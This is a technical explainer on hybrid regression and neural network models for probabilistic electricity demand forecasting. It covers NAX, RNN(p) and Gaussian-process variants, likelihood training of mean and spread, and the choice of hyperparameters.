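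Some methods fall between separate and joint fitting. Ilic and colleagues fit a linear regression, use a decision tree to find the group of observations with the largest average residual, and add a 0-or-1 variable for that group to the regression. In retail data, the group might be holidays that coincide with a promotion. They refit the whole regression and repeat. Because every coefficient can change in each round, an early estimate doesn't stay biased merely because a related variable was added later.

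Panja, Chakraborty and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic AutoRegressive Neural Networks for Accurate Long-range Forecasting*, object to the additive split itself. Two-stage hybrids assume that the linear and nonlinear patterns can be modelled separately and that the residuals contain a valid nonlinear pattern, and Panja et al. warn that accuracy may fall substantially if either assumption fails. Their network takes past values of the series and past residuals from an ARIMA model, and forecasts the series directly. They argue that it will generally do no worse than either component. This is plausible for the fit to the training data, since the network could give unneeded inputs zero weight, but extra inputs can make forecasts of new data worse.

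### When to stop at the regression

If the first model has already captured everything predictable, its residuals are noise, and the second model can only add errors. Suppose the residuals have variance $\sigma^2$ and the second model produces corrections with variance $v$ that are unrelated to them. The combined error then has variance $\sigma^2 + v$, which is larger than $\sigma^2$ unless the corrections are all zero.

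Contini, Cacciarelli and Kulahci (2025) give this warning in *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* and report a case of it. They forecast daily fuel purchases 30 days ahead for a flag carrier, a low-cost airline and one distributor's customers at Copenhagen Airport. They first fitted a seasonal ARIMA model, adding flight schedules as inputs in the airport case, and then fitted an LSTM to the residuals. Over 90 test days, the hybrid did worse than the ARIMA model alone in all three cases.

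| Series | Root mean square error, first stage alone | Root mean square error, hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| Flag carrier | 0.971 | 0.975 |
| Low-cost airline | 0.253 | 0.443 |
| Copenhagen Airport | 0.516 | 0.543 |

Adding the LSTM made a negligible difference for the flag carrier but raised the low-cost airline's forecast error by 75%. If the LSTM's corrections for the low-cost airline were unrelated to the first stage's errors, their typical size must have been about 0.36, larger than the errors themselves. An LSTM trained directly on the same airline's purchases had an error of only 0.248, so both methods were much more accurate alone than combined. The test covered only ninety days, but the result agrees with Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's comparison, in which hybrids were often less accurate than their components.

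The Greek study had the opposite result. Vartholomaios and colleagues trained on three years of hourly data and tested on 2020. Their hybrid had a root mean square error of 0.067 for solar generation, against 0.080 for Prophet and 0.081 for the tree model alone. For wind, the figures were 0.088, 0.104 and 0.110. These were point forecasts for a single hour, so they don't show whether the hybrid would predict spreads well.

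Much of the difference is probably due to what the first stage leaves in the residuals. For the flag carrier, the first stage was a seasonal ARIMA model, which already uses the series' own past, and the LSTM had only past residuals as input. In Greece, the first stage removed the seasonal pattern but left the effects of the weather, and the second model had weather forecasts among its inputs. NAX and RNN(p) resemble the Greek case because their regressions use neither weather nor past demand.

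The practical rule is to forecast a validation year with the regression alone and with the hybrid, and to keep the network only if it improves the score. The validation forecast must use the same kind of information as the real one. Azzone and Baviera made this comparison for 2011, and NAX scored better than the regression, but they used known weather. With simulated temperatures, NAX's average error for 2012 was about 6%, no better than the regression's. A planner who needed only a central forecast for each day of the next year could have used the regression alone.

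## Building the network for weather and persistence

The network's main task is to turn weather into a percentage correction to the baseline. A fixed percentage per degree can't work in New England, because demand rises in both cold and hot weather. Manzoni's plot of daily demand against temperature for 2009–2010 shows both rises, with the steeper one in hot weather.

Manzoni also fitted a cubic curve to hourly demand against temperature for 2009–2012. The printed equation has a plus sign on every term, which would put demand at 50 °F around four times higher than the highest load in the 2007–2010 data, so the squared term is almost certainly negative. With that correction, the curve is lowest near 51 °F, at about 12,800 MWh an hour. It is 19% higher at 20 °F and 77% higher at 85 °F. Part of the rise at high temperatures is due to the time of day, because the hottest hours come during the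 day, when people use more electricity anyway.

A straight line fitted to such a curve captures little of the temperature effect because the falling and rising slopes largely cancel. For New England's daily demand in 2012, Azzone and Baviera report an average error of 6.00% for the calendar regression alone and 5.80% for ARX, which adds both temperatures and an autoregressive term linearly. A straight line works much better in North-East England, where temperature affects household demand mainly through heating. Baviera and Messuti report that adding weather linearly there reduced the error from 9.94% to 5.90%.

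A regression can also fit a curved response to temperature if it includes powers of temperature and multiplies them by month dummies. The daily version of a standard benchmark by Tao Hong does this, but needs 54 explanatory variables. NAX fits a temperature curve that varies by season with 47 weights and constants.

### How three hidden units make the curve

The weighted sum that each of NAX's three hidden units starts from is its score, $a_i$. Azzone and Baviera tried two functions for converting scores into hidden values, the S-shaped sigmoid and the softmax. The softmax did better on the validation year:

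$$h_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{e^{a_1}+e^{a_2}+e^{a_3}}$$

The three values are positive and add up to 1, so each output of the network is a weighted average of three fixed levels, one for each unit. The inputs change only the weights.

An invented set of weights shows how this produces a response that changes with the season. Suppose one unit dominates in cold weather, another in hot weather and a third in between. The cold and hot units have a level of +0.20 in log demand and the mild unit −0.20. The mild unit's score is always 0. With $T$ for the temperature in °F, the other two scores are

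$$a_{\text{hot}} = \frac{T-72}{5}, \qquad a_{\text{cold}} = \frac{\theta_t - T}{10}$$

The threshold $\theta_t$ follows a half-yearly wave, from 28 °F in mid-January and mid-July to 48 °F in mid-April and mid-October. The half-yearly sine and cosine are among the network's inputs, so this wave takes only two weights. The network's correction to log demand is then:

| Date and normal temperature | 10 °F below normal | Normal | 10 °F above normal |
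|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-January, 28 °F | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| Mid-April, 48 °F | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Mid-July, 72 °F | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.15 |

Unusual warmth lowers the forecast in January and raises it in July. At normal temperatures the correction is close to zero, as it should be, because the baseline already includes the effect of normal weather. Without the moving threshold, the correction for an ordinary April day would be about −0.15.

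The same shares also determine the standard deviation, through a second set of levels. If these levels are 0.03 for the cold and mild units and 0.06 for the hot unit, the standard deviation is 0.03 in January, 0.045 on a normal July day and 0.056 on a July day ten degrees hotter.

Using shares also keeps the mean from going above the highest of its three levels, so the response flattens out in extreme heat. If a heat wave is much worse than any in the training years, the forecast will probably be too low. But the limit helps in a year-long forecast, because the outputs that the network feeds back to itself can't grow without bound.

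### The NAX equation

With $P_t = (\mu_t, \sigma_t)$ for the two outputs on day $t$, Azzone and Baviera's network first calculates its three scores, $a_t$, and then the outputs:

$$a_t = w_0 + w X_t + f P_{t-1}, \qquad P_t = l_0 + l\,\mathcal{H}(a_t)$$

$X_t$ contains the day's ten outside inputs. Manzoni confirms that they are the two temperatures and the eight regressors of the calendar regression, including the linear trend. $P_{t-1}$ adds the network's mean and standard deviation for the previous day. $\mathcal{H}$ is the softmax, and $l$ and $l_0$ turn the three shares into the two outputs.

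| Part of the equation | What it does | Number of weights |
|---|---|---|
| $w$ | connects 10 outside inputs to 3 hidden units | 30 |
| $f$ | connects the 2 previous outputs to 3 hidden units | 6 |
| $w_0$ | gives each hidden unit a constant | 3 |
| $l$ | connects 3 hidden units to 2 outputs | 6 |
| $l_0$ | gives each output a constant | 2 |
| Total | | 47 |

The three training years contain 1,095 days, or about 23 for each weight. Effectively, only 32 of the weights can change the forecast. Thirteen are redundant because adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the shares unchanged, and the two constants in $l_0$ are redundant because the shares always add up to 1.

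Three years of daily data contain less information than 1,095 independent days would, because the residuals of neighbouring days are correlated. If that correlation is 0.7 and fades geometrically, the data determine an average only about as precisely as 190 independent days. It is therefore unsurprising that three hidden units, the smallest number Azzone and Baviera tried, did best in the validation year, when they compared networks with up to ten.

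The trend is the riskiest input. If it runs from 0 to 1 over the three training years, it runs from 1 to 1.33 in the forecast year, so the network receives values outside the training range. The softmax limits the resulting error, but any link the network learned between the trend and, for example, the hot unit's share would continue into the forecast year without evidence. The network in RNN(p) has no trend input.

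### What the feedback carries forward

The feedback term $fP_{t-1}$ contains the mean and standard deviation that NAX calculated for yesterday from the weather, the date and its own earlier outputs. It resembles the autoregressive term of a standard time-series model, except that an autoregression uses yesterday's observed demand. In NAX, observed demand affects the weights during training but is never an input to the network.

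A linear version with one weather variable $x_t$ and no spread makes the difference clear. With feedback of the network's own output, the mean is

$$\mu_t = b x_t + \varphi \mu_{t-1} = b\,(x_t + \varphi x_{t-1} + \varphi^2 x_{t-2} + \dots)$$

This is a weighted sum of present and past weather. An ARX model of the residual instead has

$$R_t = b x_t + \varphi R_{t-1} + e_t = b\,(x_t + \varphi x_{t-1} + \dots) + (e_t + \varphi e_{t-1} + \dots)$$

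The second bracket contains past demand shocks $e_t$, meaning changes in demand that the weather doesn't explain.

The feedback can help in a heat wave. Buildings store heat, so people may use more air conditioning on the third hot day than on the first, even if the temperature is the same. A high mean for yesterday indicates that yesterday was hot, so the network can raise today's forecast. Now suppose a strike reduces demand by 5% on a Monday with ordinary weather. An ARX model with $\varphi = 0.7$ and access to Monday's figure would lower its forecast for Tuesday by 3.5%, but NAX's forecast would not change.

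Ignoring demand shocks reduces the accuracy of a year-ahead forecast only slightly, because the influence of the last observed demand, on the day of issue, fades quickly. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.82, like the one in the North-East England data, 14% of a shock remains after ten days and 0.3% after thirty. For the other eleven months, the mean forecast from an ARX model also depends almost entirely on weather and the calendar.

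The two models still differ after the first month. ARX uses a single coefficient for the persistence of both demand shocks and weather effects. If demand shocks last for weeks but the effect of a hot day is gone within two days, the least-squares estimate falls between the two rates and distorts the weather effect in the long forecast. NAX avoids this problem because its feedback only has to describe the lasting effect of weather.

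NAX also has the same kind of information in training as in a known-weather forecast. Networks of the related NARX type usually train on observed past values and switch to their own predictions when forecasting. Manzoni points out that NAX cannot use this method, called teacher forcing, because no dataset contains yesterday's mean and standard deviation. This makes training slower, but it estimates the spread of errors that occur without recent demand data, as needed for a year-ahead forecast.

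DeepAR, a recurrent forecasting network developed at Amazon, trains on observed past demand. To forecast, it draws a random value from the predicted distribution for the first day, treats that value as an observation when predicting the next day, and continues this way to the end of the period. Repeating the whole process many times gives many possible paths for demand. Shocks in each path carry over into the following days, so the paths show how errors on neighbouring days are related. NAX needs only one pass through the year, but its separate daily densities don't show this relationship.

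### How far back the memory goes

In the version of NAX that Manzoni describes, the forecast for a day depends on the weather of only that day and the day before, because each training example is a two-day window and the feedback starts at zero on the first day. Only the second day's output counts towards the training loss.

The memory is also narrow, because only two numbers pass from one day to the next. Yesterday's temperature and humidity can't carry over separately. Manzoni shows that the network is equivalent to a standard recurrent network, which feeds its hidden values back to itself. In NAX, however, the matrix connecting yesterday's three hidden values to today's is a product of $f$ and $l$, so it has a rank of at most two.

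Starting the feedback at zero could cause a bias. Azzone and Baviera rescale the residuals to run from 0 to 1, so a mean of zero represents the lowest residual in the training data rather than a typical one. To test this, Manzoni ran a version that processed the whole series in order and never reset the feedback. With the best of three learning rates, its average percentage error for 2012 was 1.68%, against 1.66% for a version with five-day windows. The resets therefore do little harm, and there is no sign that weather from more than a few days ago helps.

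Manzoni also compared windows of two, five and ten days, with ten training runs for each. Five days gave the lowest errors on average. A revised NAX with five-day windows had a lower percentage error than the published model in all five test years from 2012 to 2016, for example 2.06% against 2.52% in 2015. But the revision also changed the learning rate and shuffled the training windows, so we can't credit all of the improvement to the longer window. Manzoni compared the window lengths on 2012, the main test year, which makes that year's result look slightly too good.

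### RNN(p): several lags for hourly data

Hourly demand needs a longer memory in terms of steps. With feedback from the previous hour only, information about yesterday afternoon has to pass through 24 steps to reach this afternoon. If 80% of a signal survives each step, only 0.5% remains after 24. RNN(p) adds direct connections from earlier outputs. In its preferred form, with $P_t$ again for the mean and standard deviation, Baviera and Manzoni's equations become

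$$h_t = \mathcal{A}\big(b + U x_t + W_1 P_{t-1} + W_2 P_{t-2} + W_{24} P_{t-24}\big), \qquad P_t = c + V h_t$$

$U$ and $b$ replace $w$ and $w_0$ from NAX, the $W$ matrices replace $f$, and $V$ and $c$ replace $l$ and $l_0$. For both datasets, the sigmoid performed best as the activation function $\mathcal{A}$ in the validation year, so each hidden unit has a value between 0 and 1, and these values no longer have to add up to 1. The calendar inputs include waves for the hour of the day and dummy variables for the days of the week.

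The number of weights is

$$(x + py + 1)h + (h+1)y$$

for $x$ outside inputs, $p$ feedback lags, $y$ outputs and $h$ hidden units. NAX has $x=10$, $p=1$, $y=2$ and $h=3$, which gives 47. The New England model has 17 outside inputs and ten hidden units, so it needs 222 weights with one lag and 262 with three. Each additional lag costs only 20 weights.

The partial autocorrelations of the hourly residuals point to these three lags in both datasets, but feedback at those lags may not help. The correlations are between observed residuals, while the feedback contains only the network's outputs. A lag could look important because demand shocks persist, and the feedback can't capture those shocks. It could also look important because temperatures persist, in which case the current temperature may be a sufficient input. The lags should therefore be judged by whether they improve the forecasts.

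### Why several lags can make training slow

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient, which measures how the loss changes when the weight changes. In a recurrent network, a weight affects the final output directly and also through every earlier output that feeds into it. RNN(p) trains on 49-hour windows, each covering the current hour and the 48 hours before it, and starts the feedback at zero in each window.

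The calculation can follow a single chain back from the last hour to the first when there is one lag, but with lags of one and two hours, each output depends on two earlier ones, and each of those depends on two more. The version of backpropagation through time that Baviera and Manzoni analyse follows every route separately, so it repeats the calculation for an early hour each time a route reaches it. The number of calculations is a sum of Fibonacci numbers, which comes to 12 for a window of five hours, 143 for ten hours and about 20 billion for 49 hours.

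Adjoint differentiation avoids the repetition. It starts at the last hour and works backwards, calculating the total effect of each output on the loss $L$ only once:

$$\frac{dL}{dP_t} = \sum_{k} \frac{dL}{dP_{t+k}}\, V A_{t+k} W_k$$

The sum covers the later hours in the window that use $P_t$ as an input, and $A_{t+k}$ contains the slopes of the activation function at those hours. Because the effects of the later outputs are already stored, a 49-hour window takes 49 steps. Both methods give exactly the same gradient.

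The exponential growth in computation comes from following each route separately. Automatic differentiation in PyTorch and TensorFlow avoids this by adding up the effects at each output before moving further back. Neither library has a ready-made RNN(p), though, and Baviera and Manzoni wrote their own version in C++.

They also tested real-time recurrent learning, which works forwards and tracks how each recent output depends on every weight. It needs less memory than adjoint differentiation but more time, and its running time grows with the number of lags. On an Apple M1 computer, one pass through the New England training data with ten hidden units took 2.79 seconds with one lag and 8.96 seconds with three, compared with 1.08 and 1.27 seconds for adjoint differentiation. At 1.27 seconds per pass, the maximum of 500 passes takes less than eleven minutes, so computing time is no reason to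 leave out the 24-hour lag.

### How much the memory improves the forecasts

Baviera and Manzoni trained each network ten times from different starting weights and scored the known-weather forecasts. The table gives the average pinball loss in MWh and its standard error across the ten runs.

| Feedback lags (hours) | New England, 2012 | London, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 141.8 ± 2.1 | 37.7 ± 0.8 |
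| 1 | 122.1 ± 1.0 | 36.4 ± 1.6 |
| 1 and 2 | 119.1 ± 1.8 | 35.7 ± 0.6 |
| 1, 2 and 24 | 111.6 ± 1.0 | 33.6 ± 0.4 |

In New England, the network with one lag had a 14% lower loss than the one with no feedback. Adding the second lag made little difference, but adding the 24-hour lag reduced the loss by another 6%. The results were similar in the two other test years. In 2013, the loss was 148.6 MWh without feedback, 123.4 MWh with one lag and 115.1 MWh with all three. In 2014, the corresponding losses were 154.6, 126.4 and 118.6 MWh.

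In London, by contrast, the gain from adding one lag was only 3%, which is within the variation between training runs. Adding the 24-hour lag again reduced the loss by about 6%, so the evidence for it is more consistent across the two regions.

The figures without feedback come from a separate feedforward network, not from RNN(p) with its feedback removed. For New England, that network had 15 hidden units instead of ten and a different activation function (ReLU, which sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged). These differences could explain some of the 14% gap. The comparison among the three lag settings is cleaner, because the networks differ only in their feedback. Baviera and Manzoni chose the other settings for the one-lag network and applied them to all three, which if anything favours the one-lag network.

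Luck in the starting weights doesn't explain the gain from more lags either. Averaging the forecasts from the ten New England runs gave a loss of 119.5 MWh with one lag and 109.0 with three. But the size of the gain depends on the training loss. For networks that forecast a single value, going from one lag to three reduced the percentage error from 2.28% to 2.10% when training minimized squared errors, but only from 2.15% to 2.06% when it minimized absolute errors.

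The table lacks an important comparison with a feedforward network that receives earlier temperatures. Because the feedback carries only earlier weather and calendar information, a feedforward network could get much of the same information directly from the temperatures of the previous hours and the day before. Manzoni's thesis cites a proof by Miller and Hardt that a truncated feedforward network can closely approximate any stable recurrent one. The feedforward network in the table had the same outside variables as RNN(p) but not these earlier temperatures, so the results show that recent weather helps, but not that feedback is the best way to include it. Feedback does need fewer weights. Adding 48 earlier values of each of two temperatures to a network with ten hidden units would add 960 weights, although a few averages of past temperatures might do almost as well.

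### GPX: a Gaussian process in place of the network

GPX divides the work differently. Its regression includes the previous day's log demand $Y_{t-1}$ and therefore handles persistence:

$$Y_t = T_t + S_t + \gamma Y_{t-1} + R_t$$

A Gaussian process then models the effect of weather on the residual $R_t$. It has no hidden units and no fixed formula for the temperature curve. Instead, a function called the kernel specifies how closely the residuals of two days are related, given their weather. In Baviera and Messuti's model, the covariance between the residuals of days $i$ and $j$ is

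$$h(x_i, x_j) = \sigma_f^2 \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert}{\sigma_l}\right) + \sigma^2 \delta_{ij}$$

The vector $x_i$ contains seven weather variables and a yearly sine and cosine. The distance between two days uses the difference in each variable divided by that variable's standard deviation, so a variable's units don't affect its importance. But this also gives cloud cover the same importance as temperature, even if it matters less for demand. The symbol $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 when $i$ and $j$ are the same day and 0 otherwise.

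The kernel has three parameters, which Baviera and Messuti estimated by maximum likelihood from two years of data. The noise $\sigma$ is 0.030, so demand varies by about 3% from day to day for reasons the weather doesn't explain. The scale of the weather effect, $\sigma_f$, is 0.240. The length $\sigma_l$, which determines how quickly similarity fades with distance, is 87.8.

This length is very large compared with the distance between two unrelated days, which is typically about 4.2 units. Over such short distances the exponential is almost a straight line, and the expected squared difference between two days' weather effects is close to $2\sigma_f^2/\sigma_l$ times the distance between the days. The forecasts therefore depend mainly on the ratio $\sigma_f^2/\sigma_l$, and neither value means much on its own. The weather effects of two unrelated days typically differ by about 7%.

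To forecast a new day with weather $X_*$, the model compares it with all 730 training days:

$$\bar R_* = K(X_*, X)\,[K(X,X) + \sigma^2 I]^{-1} R$$

$K$ contains the first part of the kernel for each pair of days, and $R$ contains the training residuals. The result is a weighted sum of past residuals. The weights depend on how closely each day's weather resembles the new day's, and they account for overlap between similar training days. GPX therefore uses observed residuals directly to forecast, which NAX never does, but it weights them by weather rather than by how recent they are.

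The process also gives a covariance matrix for all the days in the forecast year. With $H$ for the matrix in square brackets above and $K_*$ for $K(X_*, X)$, it is

$$\mathrm{cov}(R_*) = K(X_*,X_*) - K_* H^{-1} K_*^{\top}$$

Its diagonal gives the uncertainty in the weather effect on each day, which increases when the weather is unlike anything in the training data. NAX has no such mechanism, because its standard deviation in unfamiliar weather depends on how the trained network extrapolates. As printed, the formula covers only the weather effect, so an interval for observed demand also needs $\sigma^2$ added to the diagonal.

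The other entries of the matrix show how the errors on different days move together. The autoregressive term then carries each error forward, so the variance of log demand $i$ days after the last observation $n$ is

$$\mathrm{var}(Y_{n+i}) = \mathrm{var}(R_{n+i}) + \gamma^2\,\mathrm{var}(Y_{n+i-1}) + 2\sum_{j=1}^{i-1}\gamma^j\,\mathrm{cov}(R_{n+i},R_{n+i-j})$$

With $\gamma = 0.819$, the standard deviation of the noise grows from 3.0% on the first day to 5.3% within a few weeks, even if the residuals are independent. Any positive covariances increase it further. A planner can use the same joint distribution to calculate an interval for a monthly total, which separate daily densities can't provide.

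A recurrent network can also have a joint covariance, though a less flexible one. Chen and Anitescu (2025), in *Fourier-Enhanced Recurrent Neural Networks for Electrical Load Time Series Downscaling*, break daily electricity demand in four US utility territories into hourly values. They estimate a single covariance matrix for the hours of the day from the training errors. This is simple, but it assumes that errors are as large in a calm April as in a hot July. On average, 14% of the observations in one territory and 2% in another fell outside the 95% intervals, compared with the expected 5%.

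GPX has a similar weakness, because $\sigma$ is the same on every date. This matters less in North-East England, where demand is about three times higher in winter than in summer, so a constant percentage spread is also about three times wider in megawatt-hours. New England's summers are more volatile even in percentage terms, and NAX can raise its standard deviation for them directly.

The main practical obstacle for GPX is the size of the matrix. Two years of daily data give a 730 by 730 matrix, which a laptop can handle. Four years of hourly data give one with about 35,000 rows and columns. A single copy takes nearly 10 gigabytes in standard precision, and the time needed to invert it grows with the cube of the number of rows. Approximations exist, but using them gives up the simplicity that makes GPX attractive for short daily series.

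## Training the network to output a mean and a spread

Training searches for the weights that make the observed residuals as probable as possible under the network's densities. A normal density with mean $\mu_t$ and standard deviation $\sigma_t$ gives the observed residual $r_t$ the value

$$p(r_t) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right)$$

Taking minus the logarithm turns this into the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the loss that both NAX and RNN(p) minimize:

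$$L_t = \log\sigma_t + \frac{(r_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$$

The first term favours a narrow forecast, and the second penalizes errors that are large compared with the predicted spread. If $\sigma_t$ were the same on every date, minimizing the loss would give the same mean as least squares.

The loss penalizes overconfidence more than excess caution. Predicting half the true standard deviation raises the expected loss 0.81 above its minimum, while predicting double the true value raises it by 0.32.

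The gradients of the loss for the mean and the variance are

$$\frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \mu_t} = \frac{\mu_t-r_t}{\sigma_t^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L_t}{\partial \sigma_t^2} = \frac{\sigma_t^2-(r_t-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^4}$$

The second gradient is zero when the variance equals the squared error. A very flexible network could match each day's squared error separately, but a small one has to give similar days similar variances. Its predicted variance therefore settles near the average squared error of those days.

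### Keeping the standard deviation positive

The output layer is a weighted sum, so the raw value for the standard deviation can be negative. Baviera and Manzoni take its absolute value and add $10^{-9}$. The NAX paper mentions no such step, but its likelihood contains $\sigma_t$ only as a square, so the sign of the output doesn't affect the loss.

Taking the absolute value can produce very large gradients when the raw output is close to zero. With a raw output of 0.001 and an error of 0.1, the gradient for the mean is 100,000, and that one observation outweighs the others in its batch. Adding $10^{-9}$ prevents division by zero but doesn't prevent gradients this large.

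Baviera and Manzoni name two alternatives, the exponential $e^a$ and the softplus $\log(1+e^a)$, where $a$ is the raw output. Both are always positive. With the exponential, a fixed change in $a$ changes the spread by a fixed percentage, so a large $a$ can produce a very large spread. The softplus avoids this because it grows roughly in a straight line for large $a$. The two hardly differ at small spreads. For $a=-3$, the exponential gives 0.050 and the softplus gives 0.049.

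### How badly fitted days lose their influence

Suppose the mean is wrong by 0.10, or about 10% of demand. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.02, the gradient for the mean is $0.10/0.02^2 = 250$. If it is 0.10, the gradient is 10. When the error is large, training can widen the spread instead of correcting the mean, and in this example the wider spread makes the gradient for the mean 25 times smaller.

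This weighting is right if the day is unpredictable, because a noisy observation gives little information about the mean. But the loss applies the same weighting when the error comes from a pattern that the network hasn't learned yet. If the predicted spread equals the error on each day, an error of 0.02 gives a gradient of 50 and an error of 0.10 gives a gradient of 10. Under squared error, the day with the larger error would have the larger gradient.

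*On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows how severe this effect can be. ("Heteroscedastic" means that the spread varies with the inputs.) The researchers trained a network on a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and noise of 0.01. With squared error, the network found the best fit within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian likelihood, it still missed part of the wave after ten million updates. It first fitted a straight line with a wide spread, then began to learn the curve from one end. As the predicted spread shrank in the part it had learned, the rest of the wave lost nearly all its weight in the training.

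A smaller test used a network closer to those used for demand. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) trained a network with one shared hidden layer on 500 points, two of which lay far from the rest. A network trained on squared error passed through both isolated points, but the likelihood-trained network missed one of them badly and gave it a large variance instead. In a demand series, a likelihood-trained network could similarly miss the few days of an exceptional heat wave, when a planner most needs an accurate forecast.

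### Four remedies

The simplest remedy is to train the mean first. *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nix and Weigend did this in the 1990s. They fitted the mean, froze it, fitted the variance on held-out data, and finally trained both together. Stirn and colleagues object that someone has to decide when the mean has converged, and that a separate variance network must relearn features the mean network already has. Neither objection matters much for a network that trains in minutes.

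Seitzer and colleagues instead multiply each observation's loss by $\sigma_t^{2\beta}$, and treat this factor as a constant when they calculate the gradients. The gradient for the mean becomes

$$\frac{\mu_t-r_t}{\sigma_t^{\,2-2\beta}}$$

Setting $\beta=0$ gives the ordinary likelihood, and $\beta=1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. For an error of 0.10, the effect is as follows.

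| Training loss | Gradient at spread 0.02 | Gradient at spread 0.10 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian likelihood ($\beta=0$) | 250 | 10 | 25 |
| $\beta=0.5$ | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| $\beta=1$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

They recommend starting with $\beta=0.5$. On twelve standard regression datasets, the weighted loss usually improved the mean, but not always. These are four of them, with root mean square errors:

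| Dataset | Gaussian likelihood | $\beta=0.5$ | Squared error only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 6.08 | 5.61 | 4.96 |
| Energy | 2.25 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Naval | 0.0021 | 0.0006 | 0.0004 |
| Yacht | 1.22 | 2.35 | 0.78 |

The remedy nearly doubled the error on the yacht data, which is among the smallest datasets, although the results varied a lot between splits. Training with squared error gave the best mean on all four datasets, but it doesn't provide a spread.

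Stirn and colleagues' "faithful" method goes further than $\beta=1$. It trains the mean on squared error alone and stops the variance's gradient from changing any layer that the two outputs share. The mean is therefore identical, at every training step, to that of a network without a variance output. On the naval data, this reduced the root mean square error from 0.533 to 0.025 standard deviations of the target.

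But a better mean didn't guarantee a better density. On the Boston housing data, the faithful method lowered the error from 0.374 to 0.304, but its average log-likelihood fell from −2.0 to −17.4. A drop that large probably comes from a few observations far outside very narrow forecasts. Stirn and colleagues still count this dataset in their method's favour, because they disqualify any method whose mean is significantly worse than the mean-only network's.

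In the most recent remedy, Jordahn and colleagues train a network to predict only the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit simple linear models that predict the variance from its hidden layers. They average the densities these models give. On most of their molecular, image and tabular datasets, this method matched or improved on the NLL of joint training, with a similar error in the mean. On California house prices, the beta-weighted loss did better (0.434 against 0.519).

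Jordahn and colleagues also didn't see the failure that the other remedies are meant to fix. In their experiments, ordinary likelihood training gave good means when they let the mean converge and then rescaled the variances on held-out data. They suspect that earlier researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was lowest, before the mean had finished improving. This plausibly explains some of the reported failures, but not the one on the sine wave, where ten million updates weren't enough.

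### What carries over to 47 weights

The large-network results show two problems, and only one seems likely in NAX. The unlikely one is a spread that shrinks to zero, which happens when a network is flexible enough to pass through every training point, leaving no errors from which to estimate the spread. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) analyses this case and attributes it to networks with far more capacity than the data require. NAX has 47 weights for 1,095 days, and RNN(p) has 262 for about 43,800 hours, so neither can pass through all its data.

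Training could still neglect badly fitted days. A small network can't fit everything, and the likelihood affects which days it fits poorly. In NAX, the same three hidden units also determine both the mean and the spread, so features that help describe a volatile summer must share this limited capacity with features that help predict it.

Baviera and Manzoni's results allow a direct check, because they trained RNN(p) both ways. The table shows the three-lag network's known-weather errors.

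| Dataset and test year | Trained on squared error | Trained on Gaussian likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| New England, 2012 | 2.10%, 441 MWh | 2.08%, 437 MWh |
| London, 2019 | 3.01%, 127 MWh | 2.97%, 125 MWh |

Each cell gives the mean absolute percentage error, then the root mean square error. If the likelihood had led the network to neglect many difficult hours, its root mean square error should have been clearly higher. There is no sign here that RNN(p) needs a remedy, although the two versions had slightly different settings and a yearly average could hide a problem on a few extreme days. The NAX paper has no equivalent comparison.

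The remedies would also need adapting, because yesterday's standard deviation is an input to today's mean in both models. Changing the spread therefore changes later means, even if the mean's weights are frozen. The faithful method's guarantee fails for the same reason. To use either method, a forecaster would have to remove the standard deviation from the feedback or put the spread in a separate network.

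Fitting the spread on held-out data has an advantage for a hybrid that Jordahn and colleagues don't discuss, which is that the held-out residuals include the error from extending the regression's trend into a new year. The training residuals don't include this error because they come from the years used to fit the regression. But a single held-out year contains only one such error, shared by all its days, so it isn't enough to estimate how large these errors usually are.

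Jordahn and colleagues found that as few as 200 held-out observations were enough on one of their datasets. Daily demand would need more observations because neighbouring days carry much of the same information.

I would therefore start with the ordinary likelihood, but also train a second copy of the network on squared error and compare the two on the hottest and coldest validation days.

### Choosing the other settings

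Training sets the weights, but the forecaster has to choose the number of hidden units, the learning rate and similar settings beforehand. Both papers use a grid search, which trains a network for every combination of the listed values and keeps the network that scores best on the 2011 data (2018 for London).

| Setting | NAX | RNN(p) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 10 | 5, 10, 15, 20 |
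| Activation | softmax, sigmoid | ReLU, sigmoid |
| Learning rate | six values from 0.0001 to 0.1 | five values from 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| Batch size | 50, 100, 350, all data | 32, 64, 128 |
| Weight penalty | 0, 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 | none listed |
| Training years | 1, 2, 3, 4 | fixed |
| Combinations | 4,608 | 120 |

Azzone and Baviera chose a batch size of 50, a penalty of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.003. That learning rate isn't in their printed grid, so either the grid is incomplete or they adjusted the value afterwards. For the probabilistic New England model, Baviera and Manzoni chose a learning rate of 0.001 and a batch size of 64.

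With 4,608 candidates and a single validation year, the winner was probably chosen partly by luck. Its validation score is therefore too optimistic, which is why the separate test year matters. Brusaferri, Matteucci and colleagues, in *Probabilistic day-ahead energy price forecast by a Mixture Density Recurrent Neural Network*, reduce the influence of luck by validating on five successive periods, adding each to the training data before validating on the next. Few demand series are long enough for each period to be a whole year.

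A weight penalty adds a multiple of the squared or absolute weights to the loss, which favours smoother responses. Wong-Toi and colleagues apply separate penalties to a mean network and a variance network. When the penalty on the mean was too strong relative to the one on the variance, the predicted mean went flat and the spread widened to cover the pattern it missed. When both penalties were weak, the mean followed the noise and the spread shrank towards zero. NAX lists a single penalty, so its search couldn't adjust the smoothness of the two outputs separately.

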